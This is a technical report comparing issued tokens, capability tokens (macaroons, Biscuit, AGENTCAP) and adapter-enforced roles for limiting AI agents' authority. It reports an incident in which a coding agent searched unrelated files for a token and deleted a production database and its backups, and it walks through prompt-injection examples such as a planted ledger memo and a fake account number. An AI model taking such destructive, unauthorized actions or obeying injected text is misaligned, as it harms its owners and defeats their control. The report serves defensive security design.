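# Short-lived, lease-based runtime credentials for AI agents: issued tokens, capability tokens and adapter-enforced roles compared

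## What does it mean to lease authority to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as a file reader, a database client or a function that posts a message. The agent needs authority to read or change anything outside the model. On computer networks, authority usually takes the form of a *credential*, which is data that a target system accepts as proof that a caller may act. The *target system* is the service, database or platform where the action takes effect. Passwords, access tokens and API keys (long secret strings that a program sends with each request) are all credentials.

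Leasing authority to an AI agent means giving it permission that expires automatically unless a trusted party renews it. The permission can expire at a set time, after a set number of uses, or when a step of the work finishes. The usual alternative is a *standing credential*, which stays valid whether or not any task needs it. Security engineers now argue that standing credentials are a poor fit for agents, partly because agents work in short bursts and partly because of how language models handle text.

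### How an agent reaches a target system today

A language model only produces text, so another program has to carry out its actions. In the usual arrangement, described in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a host program shows the model a list of tool definitions. The model writes a structured call that names a tool and supplies its arguments. The host executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads before its next step. When an agent reads a log file, for example, the model writes the request and the host sends it with a credential that the storage service accepts.

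That credential often comes from a person or a configuration file. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how people commonly give agents their own passwords or run agents under their own local accounts. Developers also give agents long-lived API keys, because that is often the fastest way to get a prototype working. Such a key does not prove identity, so anyone with a copy can use it, and it often gives access to a whole service when the task needs only part of it. Copies are left unprotected in configuration files and logs. Fisher and Galluzzo stress that these problems are decades old and that agents make them worse. Their post pointed readers to draft advice on managing tokens, and in September NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse.

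An agent's key can remain valid long after its task ends. In *The Agent Access Model*, a 2026 proposal from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock traces this mismatch to service accounts, which are accounts that belong to a program instead of a person. Companies designed them for long-lived software such as a payroll system, and often gave them long-lived keys with broad permissions. An agent often finishes its task in minutes, but the key remains in memory, logs or environment variables, where a thief can steal and reuse it. Neither Silverlock nor NIST measures how long agents' keys last in practice, but a hypothetical example shows the scale. If a task takes ten minutes and the key works for ninety days, the agent needs the key for less than 0.01 percent of that time. If the task runs every night, the figure is about 0.7 percent. The rest of the time, the key is useful only to someone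 who shouldn't have it or to an agent that finds it by accident.

In April 2026, PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms, gave a coding agent a routine task in its staging environment, a private area for testing code. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent ran into a credential mismatch, searched unrelated files, found an API token for the hosting provider Railway, and used it to delete the production database and its volume-level backups. The founder, Jer Crane, whom The Daily WTF quotes, had created the token to add and remove custom web domains. He did not know that it also gave authority over Railway's entire API, including deletion. A news account in the AI Incident Database describes a 30-hour operational crisis.

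This is one case, and much of it rests on the founder's account. But even if PocketOS had given the agent a perfectly scoped ten-minute credential for the staging task, the agent could still have found the other token. Arguments for short-lived credentials can obscure the fact that leases help only to the extent that they *replace* standing credentials. A lease provides very little protection if a forgotten root key is still available.

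The speed matters too, since nobody can intervene in nine seconds. Both NIST and Silverlock warn against relying on a person to approve every step. People who face a stream of mostly harmless requests learn to click "allow" without reading, as Silverlock says they did with the permission prompts in Windows. So somebody has to set the limits of an agent's authority before the agent starts, and software has to enforce them.

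### Misled models and confused deputies

No attacker took part in the PocketOS case, but attackers can exploit an agent because a model receives both its instructions and its working material as text and can confuse the two. *Prompt injection* is text in material the agent reads that steers it towards someone else's aims. Silverlock gives the example of a nightly finance agent that compares a settlement report with two ledgers. Someone has added a ledger memo saying that, for audit purposes, the full account history should go into a support case at the payment processor. The agent reads the memo and tries to comply. At this point nothing has been stolen, and every credential involved is genuine.

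Security researchers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*, meaning that it has legitimate authority and someone induces it to use that authority for a party that lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, and the operating system let it write to any file in that directory. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output wiped out the billing records.

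According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own license over the directory, and could not specify which one to use for a given write. The engineers first added a system call to switch between the two. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the rules grew more complicated.

Hardy recommends solving this problem with *capabilities*, an idea that computer scientists at MIT had worked out by 1966. In their design, each computation had a list of capabilities, each of which pointed to one object and indicated what the computation could do with it. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines a capability as an "unforgeable ticket" that grants access to whoever presents it. Under such a scheme, the user at Tymshare could not have caused harm just by typing the name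 of the billing file, because the user would have had to give the compiler a ticket for that file and didn't have one.

The more familiar alternative is the access control list, which is kept with the resource and names everyone who may use it. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes access control lists and capabilities as two ways to read the same table, with resources as rows and agents as columns. Each row is an access control list, and each column is the set of capabilities that one agent holds. The paper favors capabilities where agents come and go, arguing that they scale better and make delegation easier.

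Surapani and colleagues treat prompt injection as a variant of Hardy's confused deputy problem, in which untrusted content causes an agent to misuse the human user's authority. I think the analogy correctly describes whose authority is misused, but it gives an incomplete account of the agent as the deputy.

 

The user told Hardy's compiler where to write, whereas a language model chooses the tool, the target and the content itself after reading text from several parties. An agent that properly holds two capabilities can therefore still combine them in a way its owner would forbid.

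### Least privilege and the lease

Capabilities settle which authority a program is using, while an equally old rule, *least privilege*, governs how much it should have. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Two years later Saltzer and Schroeder made it one of eight design principles for protecting information. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges that the job requires, mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or an error. Taken literally, the rule implies a time limit, because the job requires no privileges once it has finished.

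The lease, a way to make authority expire, came from research on file caching, where security was not the main concern. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) describes how many machines can keep local copies of files from a central server without ever relying on an outdated copy. If the server had to get every machine's approval before changing a file, a crashed machine could block the change by never answering. A lease avoids this by giving a machine certain rights over a file for a fixed term. In the paper's example, a workstation obtains a ten-second lease on a program file. If it needs the file again five seconds later, it uses its own copy without asking the server. After ten seconds, it has to check with the server. If someone installs a new version while the workstation is unreachable, the server waits for the lease to expire and then makes the change.

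Shorter leases need more frequent renewal. Using their model and measurements from a system called V, Gray and Cheriton calculated that a ten-second term on an unshared file would cut checking traffic to a tenth of what a zero-second term needs, and that much longer terms would save little more.

As with Gray and Cheriton's leases, the party that grants authority to an agent does not have to reach the holder to end it. Their lease lengths do not suit agents, however, because they planned for crashes and lost messages, and a crashed machine does nothing in the time left on its lease. A thief or a misled agent may do a great deal in that time, and the nine-second incident at PocketOS would have fitted inside a ten-second lease. An agent's lease therefore has to limit what the holder can do as well as how long the authority lasts.

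### Identity, grant and credential

Discussions of agent security often conflate three questions: who the agent is, what it may do, and what object carries that permission while the agent runs.

An *identity* specifies who an agent is, and authentication verifies it. Surapani and colleagues point out that knowing which agent sent a request does not establish that the agent may do what it asks on behalf of a particular person. That requires a *grant*, the policy decision that an agent may perform certain operations. In Silverlock's example, a grant lets one agent, working on one task, read three named tables for ten minutes. Because this grant expires automatically, it is also a *lease*. Many grants refer to a *role*, a named set of permissions such as "log reader", so administrators don't have to list every operation for every agent.

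A grant is a decision, and a credential puts it into effect. The *issuer* is the trusted service that decides on a request for authority and creates the credential. The credential's *time to live* (TTL) is how long it stays valid after the issuer creates it. A lease also has a TTL, which can differ from the credential's. For example, an agent on a one-hour lease might use four fifteen-minute credentials in turn.

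A demonstration in Red Hat's *The last mile* (2026) shows that the three are distinct. In it, people delegate work to agents, and an agent gets only the permissions it shares with the person delegating. Alice belongs to the engineering and finance departments, and an agent called summarizer-tech can handle both. When she delegates to it, the system asks Amazon's cloud for a fifteen-minute credential that covers those two departments' storage folders. Carol belongs to human resources. When she delegates to the same agent, the system verifies both identities but finds that their permissions do not overlap, so it refuses the grant and does not request a credential.

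An ordinary API key is a working credential with no identity behind it. An agent can also have a grant without holding a credential, if trusted software makes the call for it. This software, called an *adapter*, sits between the agent and the target system and translates an approved request into something the target accepts.

### A release agent and three ways to equip it

One small example will serve for the rest of the discussion. A software company runs a release agent, which does three things each time a new version is ready:

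1. It reads the build logs, the records that the automated build leaves behind, from one folder of a storage bucket. Other teams keep their files in the same bucket.
2. It hands the analysis of those logs to a sub-agent, a second agent that it starts for this purpose. The sub-agent needs to read the logs and has no business posting anything.
3. It posts a status message to the release channel of a chat service. The service's own permissions are coarse: a credential that can post in this channel can post in every other channel too.

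All of this takes a few minutes. Many people can influence the text in the logs, for example through the name of a test or an error message, so the agent could pick up an injected instruction while reading and cause damage by following it when it posts.

The company can lease authority to the agent in three ways. An *issued token* is a short-lived credential from an issuer, with permissions set by a role or scope already defined in the target system. A *capability token* is a signed token that itself specifies which action its holder may perform, on which resource and within which limits. An *adapter-enforced role* is a set of allowed operations. An adapter checks each of the agent's calls against this set and uses a credential that the agent never holds.

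An issued token works well for reading the logs, because large storage services can already restrict a temporary credential to one folder. Red Hat built this for Amazon's S3 storage, where Amazon itself rejects attempts to read outside the permitted folders.

A capability token suits the hand-off to the sub-agent. The release agent can use its own token to derive another with the same or less authority, which is called *attenuation*. *AGENTCAP* (2026) describes a design for agents in which the derived token must keep its parent's action and resource, and cannot allow more calls or expire later than its parent. Red Hat lists Biscuit, a capability format, as a longer-term option for such chains of delegation, and describes its adoption as early.

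The company needs an adapter-enforced role for the status message because the chat service offers no credential narrow enough to give the agent. An adapter can keep the broad credential and let through only posts to the release channel. Red Hat proposes the same approach for Slack, with a filtering proxy that blocks calls outside the agent's permissions, but it had implemented only the S3 connection.

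Red Hat uses "adapter" for every component that translates permissions for a target, including the one that obtains S3 credentials and passes them to the agent. The agent then holds an issued token. This report uses "adapter-enforced role" only where the agent receives nothing it could leak.

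## How do short-lived tokens from an issuing service work?

The release agent can read its build logs with an issued token. The host program proves its identity to an issuer, which checks the request against a policy and returns a token that works for a few minutes or hours. Engineers used this pattern before they had agents. *Decoupling Identity from Access* (2025) describes it for automated jobs that build and test software, where a broker checks each job's identity and issues a credential that lasts minutes.

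### The first proof of identity

An issuer needs evidence of who is requesting a token. If that evidence is a password in a configuration file, the company still relies on a standing credential, and a thief who copies the password can request new tokens for as long as it works. The usual solution is for the platform that started the program to supply the evidence.

Suppose the release agent runs on Kubernetes, a system that runs programs in small groups of containers called pods. Each pod runs under a service account. According to Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts*, a component on each machine requests a signed token for the pod from the cluster's central API server, puts it in a file inside the pod and replaces it before it expires. This means nobody has to copy a secret into the agent's configuration. The token contains the service account's name, the pod's name, an expiry time and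 an *audience*, which is the service that should accept it.

Kubernetes used to store these tokens as ordinary secrets. *KEP-1205*, the Kubernetes proposal for the replacement, criticized that design because a stolen token stayed valid for as long as the service account existed. The new design still depends on one long-lived secret, the private key that signs the tokens, and anyone who stole it could forge an identity for any pod in the cluster. But the key is kept with the cluster's control software, which the agent has no reason to access, and guarding one key is easier than guarding a password for every agent.

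The identity token also needs protection, because it is a file that an agent could read. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents on Kubernetes, recommends giving every agent a separate service account and turning off the automatic token on any pod that does not call the Kubernetes API, especially the sandboxes where agents run code. For identities that must work across several clusters or outside Kubernetes, it suggests SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running programs, and SPIRE, the software that implements it.

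A service outside the cluster can verify the token's signature, audience and expiry time itself. This is quick, but the service will keep accepting a deleted pod's token until it expires. Alternatively, the service can submit the token to the cluster's API server, which also checks that the pod still exists.

### A credential for the build logs

The release agent's logs are in Amazon's S3 storage, so the issuer is Amazon's Security Token Service (STS). One issuance goes like this:

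1. The host program sends STS its identity token, the name of the role it wants and a lifetime. AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, has an operation for this that accepts a signed token from a known identity provider, so the agent's machine stores no AWS key.
2. STS verifies the token and consults the role's *trust policy*, which lists who may take on the role. If the caller is not on the list, the process ends here.
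3. STS creates an access key ID, a secret key and a session token, all with the same expiry time.
4. The host program uses these three values to request a log file. AWS checks that they are valid and that their permissions cover the file, and it repeats both checks on every later request.
5. Once the expiry time passes, AWS rejects the credential. If the agent still has work to do, the host program goes back to the first step, at the cost of another round trip.

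The permissions come from two documents. An administrator writes the role's policy in advance, and it has to cover everything the role might ever need. The caller can add a *session policy* for the task at hand. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, the reference page for the standard version of this operation, the credential gets the intersection of the two:

effective permissions = role policy ∩ session policy

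Suppose the role allows reading from every folder in the bucket, and the session policy allows reading and deleting in the build-log folder. The agent can then read the build logs. It cannot delete them, because the role does not allow deletion, and it cannot read other teams' files, because the session policy does not include them. A caller therefore cannot use a session policy to add permissions that the role lacks. But the session policy is optional, and a caller that omits it gets all of the role's permissions.

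AWS also limits session policies to 2,048 characters of plain text, which is enough to list a few folders but not many individual files. If each file's full name took eighty characters, only about twenty would fit.

For agents, AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends setting broad limits in the role and limits for a single operation in the session policy, with sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. It recommends enforcing limits that depend on the user at the resource, which can check the user's identity. AWS also suggests adding conditions, such as the network a call has to come from, so that a stolen credential works in fewer places.

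### Alice's two folders and Carol's none

Software has to write a session policy for each task. In Red Hat's demonstration, a service called a credential gateway does this. When Alice delegates to the agent summarizer-tech, a policy engine computes the overlap between her permissions and the agent's. The gateway then writes a session policy that names the two folders they share, and calls STS. Carol works in human resources and shares no folders with the agent, so the gateway returns an error before contacting STS, and no credential is issued that could be stolen.

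Red Hat describes AWS as a backstop because a bug in the gateway cannot grant more access than the session policy allows. This protection is limited because the gateway also writes the session policy. If a bug added the human resources folder to Carol's policy, AWS would check that policy against the role, and a role that serves every department would allow the access. The role therefore sets the limit on what a gateway bug can expose. A company worried about such bugs could create a separate role for each department, though it would then have more roles to maintain.

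### Recording on whose behalf an agent acts

The gateway can compute an overlap only if the token it receives identifies both Alice and the agent. Red Hat creates such tokens with *token exchange*, an extension of OAuth that the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 8693 in 2020. OAuth is the standard behind most prompts to let one app use a person's account with another.

The agent's software sends Alice's token and its own to an *authorization server*, which is OAuth's name for an issuer. If the server approves, it returns a new token with Alice as the subject and summarizer-tech in a separate `act` (actor) field. If summarizer-tech then hands work to a second agent, another exchange puts the second agent in the `act` field and nests summarizer-tech inside it. RFC 8693 also allows impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Alice, so the target system cannot distinguish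 the agent's actions from hers.

Kubernetes has its own arrangement, which falls between the two. According to *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, an agent adds the user's name to its request, and Kubernetes records both identities in the audit log but checks the request against the *user's* permissions. If Alice is an administrator, the agent acts with an administrator's authority, whereas Red Hat's overlap would limit it to what the agent itself is allowed to do. As a safeguard, the paper's framework restricts which users an agent may impersonate.

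Recording a delegation in a token does not narrow its scope, so either the authorization server must choose a narrow scope or a later component, such as the gateway, must work one out. This matters most with longer delegation chains. Under RFC 8693, a target system bases its decision on the subject and the current actor and treats earlier actors as information only, whereas Red Hat's gateway extracts the whole chain and gives it to the policy engine. The two approaches give the same result with one agent. With a sub-agent, a target that strictly follows the RFC will ignore the limits on the intermediate agent unless the authorization server applied them when it created the token.

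### Tying a token to one server

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between AI applications and the servers that offer tools. *Authorization* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) sets out MCP's current authorization rules, which build on OAuth and date from the July 28, 2026 revision.

A client first contacts a protected tool server without a token. The server rejects the request, and its reply directs the client to the right authorization server and usually lists the *scopes*, or named permissions, that the request needs. The client then requests a token and must name the tool server in the `resource` parameter. The tool server must check that it is the token's intended audience, and must not accept or pass on any other token.

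For example, the release agent might use one MCP server for its logs and another, run by a stranger, to format release notes. If the stranger takes the token the agent sends for formatting and tries it on the log server, the audience check makes the log server refuse it. The check doesn't stop a thief who copies a token issued for the log server, a problem that sender-constrained tokens address.

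The protection has gaps. In its security guidance, Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that tokens are tied to one server only if the authorization server supports it, though clients must send the parameter regardless. Authorization is also optional in MCP, and the rules apply only to servers reached over HTTP. A tool server that runs as a local process takes its credentials from its environment instead, and Silverlock lists environment variables among the places where agents' long-lived keys end up.

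Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, counts six refinements in the July revision, none of which introduced the link between a token and one server. Several concern where a response came from. Others concern long tasks, where an agent may find partway through that it needs more permission. The tool server then returns an error that lists the missing scopes, and the client requests a new token with both the old scopes and the new ones. The agent keeps the permissions it still needs, but its token tends to gain scopes as the task goes on. For example, an agent that starts with permission to read files and later needs to write one finishes with a token for both.

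Long tasks may also use a *refresh token*, which a client exchanges for new access tokens without asking the user again. MCP requires clients to keep refresh tokens confidential and lets the authorization server decide whether to issue them. Shortening access tokens to five minutes adds little security if a month-long refresh token is stored next to them.

### Database users created on demand

Many databases still expect a username and password. A *secrets manager*, a service that stores and issues credentials, can create these when an agent needs them. HashiCorp's Vault and its open-source fork, OpenBao, both do this, and Red Hat lists the method as its choice for PostgreSQL databases.

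An administrator first gives Vault a privileged database account and writes a template in SQL, the database's command language. The template might create a user and let it read two tables. When the host program requests access, Vault fills in a random username and password, runs the commands and returns the login with a *lease identifier* and a lease duration.

The host program can renew the lease by sending the identifier back. Each renewal extends the lease from the time of the request, but the maximum lifetime runs from when Vault created the user. Suppose a lease lasts ten minutes with a maximum of thirty, and the host program renews it at minutes 8, 16 and 24. The first two renewals move the expiry to minutes 18 and 26. The third would move it to minute 34, but Vault limits it to minute 30. After that, the agent needs a new user and a new decision.

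When the lease expires, Vault logs in with its privileged account and deletes the user. If Vault cannot reach the database at minute 30, the deletion fails and the user remains until a later attempt succeeds. PostgreSQL also lets the template set an expiry date on the password, which at least stops new logins. AWS doesn't need to delete anything because it stops accepting the credential at the expiry time.

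The privileged account is itself a powerful standing credential. Red Hat's gateway likewise holds database root passwords and the private keys of GitHub Apps, integrations that can obtain temporary tokens for chosen code repositories. Agents never see these secrets, but someone still has to protect them.

### How short the lifetimes can be

The platforms set very different limits. The AWS figures below come from its AssumeRole reference, and the Kubernetes figures come mainly from *Projected Volumes* and the server options in *kube apiserver*. GitHub's fixed one-hour limit and Vault's 32-day limit are long-standing settings, but operators should confirm them for the version they use.

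| Credential | Shortest | Default | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS role session | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours if the role allows it; 1 hour if one role assumes another |
| Kubernetes service account token, on request | 10 minutes | 1 hour | 2³² seconds (about 136 years), unless an administrator sets a lower maximum |
| Kubernetes service account token, added to a pod automatically | Depends on server settings | Up to 1 year | Up to 1 year |
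| GitHub App installation token | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| Vault database user | Chosen by the operator | 32 days | 32 days, unless the operator changes it |

Red Hat's demonstration used fifteen-minute sessions, the shortest AWS allows. According to its post, sessions can last up to twelve hours, but a gateway that keeps no AWS key and calls AssumeRole from its own role would be limited to one hour.

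Kubernetes documents a minimum token lifetime of 600 seconds, and *validation* (2025), the Kubernetes package that checks token requests, sets the same minimum. However, *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) reports that its prototype, which checks a signed approval before changing cloud infrastructure, requested 60-second tokens from the live API. Those experiments ran on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service, version 1.28. Kubernetes documented the same 600-second minimum in 2021 and for version 1.30, so the rule does not seem to have changed around the version used in the experiments.

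A standard API server should therefore have rejected the paper's requests. Perhaps the broker stopped using each token after 60 seconds, since the design includes its own time check. But that would not make a stolen token expire any sooner, so ten minutes is the safer lifetime to plan for.

The automatic token in a Kubernetes pod can stay valid for up to a year, even though Kubernetes replaces the one in the pod's file roughly every hour. A server option that is on by default extends these tokens, even where an administrator has set a lower maximum. The developers added it so that older programs would not fail during the move to the new system. Someone who copies the token may be able to use it for months if the pod keeps running. A company that wants a ten-minute token has to turn off the automatic one and request its own.

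The maximum token lifetime is 136 years, which is too long to serve as a lease. Red Hat's *Allow users to set apiServerArguments --service-account-max-token-expiration*, a feature request for the company's Kubernetes distribution, proposes letting administrators lower the maximum, because users could create almost permanent tokens that the cluster keeps no record of. The server may also return a token that lasts longer or shorter than requested, according to the command-line help that Red Hat quotes in a related entry, so the host program should read the actual expiry time.

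### Limits that an issued token cannot express

A limit on an issued token works only if the target system can check it. AWS can check the operation, resource, time and network, among other things, but it often cannot check the value of an argument.

*Sovereign Execution Broker* describes an agent approved to open port 443, the usual port for encrypted web traffic, on a firewall. An AWS session policy can limit the agent to adding inbound rules to one set of firewall rules. Where AWS cannot also restrict the port number, the same credential would let the agent open port 22, which administrators use for remote login. The broker solves this by sending the call through a proxy that reads the request and checks the port, so the design needs an adapter as well as a token.

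These credentials also usually can't limit the number of times they are used. The broker accepts each approval only once, so nobody can use it to get a second credential. But AWS will repeatedly accept a fifteen-minute credential from STS for any call within its permissions. At one call per second, a single approval allows 900 calls.

Limiting a credential to a particular purpose is even harder. Surapani and colleagues argue that the decision to allow a request should be made when an agent calls a tool, because an agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for that request. For example, the release agent needs the build logs to write a short status message, but an injected instruction could make it search the same logs for a password that someone printed by mistake. S3 receives the same request in both cases, and the credential is valid for it.

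## How do signed capability tokens work, and how are they passed on?

The release agent's AWS credential refers to a role, and AWS has to look up what that role allows in its own records. A capability token contains the permission itself, for example that its holder may read the build-log folder until 14:10. The target system needs no account or role for the holder. It only has to use the token's signature to check that a trusted issuer wrote the permission and that nobody has loosened it since.

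Early capability systems did not need signatures, because the operating system kept each program's capabilities where the program could not alter them. A token on a network passes through machines that the issuer does not control, so it needs cryptographic protection. The same cryptography can let a holder narrow a token and pass it on without contacting the issuer, which an AWS session policy does not allow.

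### Macaroons

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) showed how to do this with little more than a keyed hash. Like a web cookie, a macaroon is a token that anyone with a copy can use, but it also contains a list of restrictions, called *caveats*. The target system accepts a request only if every caveat holds.

The signature relies on HMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and returns a short string. Anyone with the key can compute the same string from the same message, but doing so without the key is infeasible, and the string does not reveal the key.

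S3 does not accept macaroons, so suppose the company runs a small log service in front of the bucket. The service has a secret root key, K. The release agent's token and the sub-agent's narrower one come about like this:

1. The log service picks a random identifier for the new token and computes a first signature:

   s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

2. It adds two caveats, each time using the previous signature as the key:

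   s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "folder = build-logs")

   s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "time < 14:10")

   It then sends the release agent's host program the identifier, the two caveats and s₂. It does not send K, s₀ or s₁.

3. The sub-agent only has to read the logs of build 512, and five minutes is enough. The host program adds three more caveats:

   s₃ = HMAC(s₂, "operation = read")

   s₄ = HMAC(s₃, "build = 512")

   s₅ = HMAC(s₄, "time < 14:05")

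   The sub-agent gets the identifier, all five caveats and s₅. Nobody has contacted the log service.

4. The sub-agent's request includes all of this. The log service uses the identifier to find K, recomputes the chain and compares the result with s₅. If they match, it checks each caveat against the request.

Suppose an injected instruction leads the sub-agent to try to drop the last caveat so that it can keep reading until 14:10. It would have to present s₄, the signature for the shorter list, but it has only s₅. Because s₄ was the key that produced s₅, the sub-agent would have to work backwards from HMAC's output to its key. Deleting or editing a caveat in the middle fails too, because the log service's calculation would no longer end at s₅. The sub-agent can add "time < 18:00", but the 14:05 limit still applies.

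Adding a caveat is easy because the last signature is used as the key for the next one. López-Alt (2013), in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*, formalized the scheme's security with definitions and several constructions.

The release agent's host program still has s₂, and if the sub-agent can read the memory or files where the program keeps it, the narrower token restricts nothing. Caveats also limit only what they mention. The release agent's own token has no caveat about operations, so it would allow deletion if the log service later added a delete function. To prevent this, Birgisson and colleagues suggest that a service refuse the new operation by default, or that caveats name the version of the service they apply to.

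### Caveats that another service has to confirm

A macaroon can also require evidence from a third party. For example, the sub-agent's access might depend on the company's job scheduler confirming that the release is still in progress. To require this, the release agent's host program creates a new key, R, and adds a caveat that contains R in two encrypted forms. The log service can decrypt one because the encryption key is a signature that it can recompute from K. Only the scheduler can decrypt the other, which also contains the condition to check.

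The sub-agent sends the scheduler the part of the caveat meant for it. If the release is still running, the scheduler returns a second macaroon, called a *discharge*, whose chain of signatures starts from R. The discharge can have its own caveats, such as expiry after thirty seconds. Before using the discharge, the sub-agent's host program combines the discharge's signature with the main macaroon's, so that a dishonest service that receives the pair cannot reuse the discharge elsewhere.

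In this arrangement, the release agent's host program sets a condition and a scheduler confirms that it is met. The log service can enforce the condition without having any information about it or the scheduler. Birgisson and colleagues consider these third-party caveats their main innovation. For agents, the most obvious use of such caveats is to tie authority to the state of a task, which a fixed expiry time can only approximate.

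### Biscuit and public keys

Only a service that has K can check a macaroon, and anyone who has K can create a macaroon with any permissions. This works well for a single log service. If ten services had to accept the same tokens, all ten would need K, and an attacker who broke into one could forge tokens for the other nine.

Birgisson and colleagues outlined a public-key version that avoids this, but they preferred HMAC for its speed. On their server, computing one HMAC took 2.8 microseconds. Signing with RSA, a widely used public-key method, took 458 microseconds, and creating an RSA key pair took 54,000. Newer signature methods create key pairs much faster.

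Biscuit, a format that came out of the hosting company Clever Cloud, uses one of these newer methods, Ed25519. The private key creates a signature, and anyone with the public key can verify it but cannot create another. The specification, *Biscuit, a bearer token with offline attenuation and decentralized verification*, divides a token into blocks. The first block contains the holder's rights, and later blocks restrict them. Leaving out a marker for the signature method, the issuer signs the first block like this:

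sig₀ = sign(private key 0, block 0 + public key 1)

The issuer creates key pair 1 at random for this token and includes private key 1 in it. To narrow the token, the release agent's host program creates key pair 2 and signs a new block:

sig₁ = sign(private key 1, block 1 + public key 2)

In the sub-agent's copy, private key 2 replaces private key 1. A verifier needs only public key 0. It uses that key to check the first block, which contains public key 1, then uses public key 1 to check the second block, and so on. Finally, it checks that the private key in the token matches the last public key. A sub-agent that removed the second block would need private key 1 to pass this check, and its copy doesn't contain that key.

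A holder can also *seal* a token by replacing the final private key with a signature. After that, nobody can add blocks to narrow it further, but anyone who has the token can still pass on an exact copy.

Biscuit also changes how people write restrictions. In Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021), its developers complain that a macaroon caveat is basically a string of bytes, so every service has to invent and test its own way to express conditions. Biscuit uses a version of Datalog, a small logic language. The sub-agent's restrictions might look like this:

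```
check if operation("read");
check if resource($r), $r.starts_with("build-logs/512/");
check if time($t), $t < 2026-12-05T14:05:00Z;
```

Biscuit's richer language brings a new risk, because a block can contain facts as well as checks. The sub-agent could add a block stating as a fact that it has the right to read the payroll folder. By default, a service's own rules consider only facts from the first block and from the service itself, so the forged right has no effect. A service can also choose to trust blocks signed with a particular outside key. This lets third parties confirm facts, but the system's security then also depends on the key's owner.

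### AGENTCAP's token, field by field

Macaroons and Biscuits can restrict authority, but somebody still has to decide which restrictions a task needs. *AGENTCAP* adds a policy engine that makes this decision for every tool call. When the model proposes a call, a wrapper around the agent's tools requests a token from the policy engine. If the engine approves the call, it signs a token with Ed25519, and a gateway in front of the tool verifies the token before the call goes through.

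The token has thirteen fields. In the table below, the payment limits come from the prototype's "send money" policy, while the names, times and current trust score are illustrative.

| Field | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token identifier | A unique label | Token 81 |
| Agent | The agent that may use the token | Household assistant |
| Action | The kind of operation | Write |
| Resource | What the operation applies to | Transfers from the bank account |
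| Intent | The purpose that the model declared | Pay a bill |
| Session | The session in which the token works | Session 12 |
| Trust score | The agent's score, from 0 to 1, when the engine issued the token | 0.8 |
| Issue time | When the engine issued the token | 14:00:00 |
| Expiry | When the token stops working | 14:00:30 |
| Call budget | How many calls it allows at the start | 1 |
| Prerequisites | Capabilities that the agent must already have | Read the balance |
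| Exclusion groups | Groups used to rule out dangerous combinations | Financial writes |
| Audit reference | The log entry for the decision | Entry 3307 |

Suppose a user gives the assistant an account number and asks it to pay the electricity bill. The assistant first gets a token to read the balance, because the policy requires a valid one from the same session. The model then proposes the transfer and declares that the purpose is to pay a bill. The policy engine makes seven checks in order:

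1. The agent is not in a sandbox because of earlier trouble.
2. The requested tool is in the catalog.
3. The recipient comes from a trusted source.
4. The policy allows the declared intent. For this tool, it allows paying a bill and sending a payment.
5. The agent's trust score is at least 0.8.
6. The agent has the balance token.
7. The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others from the same session.

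If any check fails, the engine refuses. Otherwise, the assistant gets a token for one transfer within thirty seconds.

The check on the recipient matters most when someone has misled the model. For example, an attacker might write in the description of an old transaction that the electricity company has a new account number. If the model proposes a payment to that number, the action, resource and intent would all pass their checks. But the engine tracks which sources supplied each value, and it refuses the payment because the number appears only in text that the policy marks as untrusted. It would accept the number if it also appeared in the user's own request. The declared intent gives much weaker protection, because a misled model can declare that any payment is a bill.

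None of the token's thirteen fields contains the recipient or the amount. The engine checks the recipient before it issues the token, but the gateway then checks only the agent, action, resource, expiry, revocation and remaining budget, so it would not catch a change of recipient between the two stages. The design trusts the wrapper to send the same arguments that the engine approved. A macaroon could close this gap with a caveat that names the recipient.

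The trust score can also lock out an agent that has done nothing wrong. By default, agents start at 0.8, exactly the score they need to send money. Any refusal multiplies the score by 0.7, so a single one reduces it to 0.56. Each normal outcome then raises the score by one percent of its remaining distance from 1, so the agent needs 79 of them before it can send money again.

### AGENTCAP's delegation rule

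An agent with an AGENTCAP token can derive a token for another agent in the same session. The derived token has to meet five conditions, with the parent's values on the right:

- new action = action
- new resource = resource
- new budget ≤ budget
- new expiry ≤ expiry
- new depth < depth

Depth is the number of further hand-offs a token allows. Suppose the release agent may read the build-log folder up to 20 times until 14:10, with a depth of 2. It could give the sub-agent up to five reads until 14:05, with a depth of 1. The sub-agent could pass on part of that with a depth of 0, and the chain would end there. The policy must also explicitly allow one type of agent to delegate to the other. In the banking policy, a supervisor may delegate to a worker, with a maximum depth of 3.

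The delegating agent signs each hand-off. When the last agent makes a call, the gateway works back from that agent's token to the original. It verifies each signature, compares each delegated token with its parent, and checks whether any token has been revoked. It repeats all these checks on every call instead of reusing earlier results.

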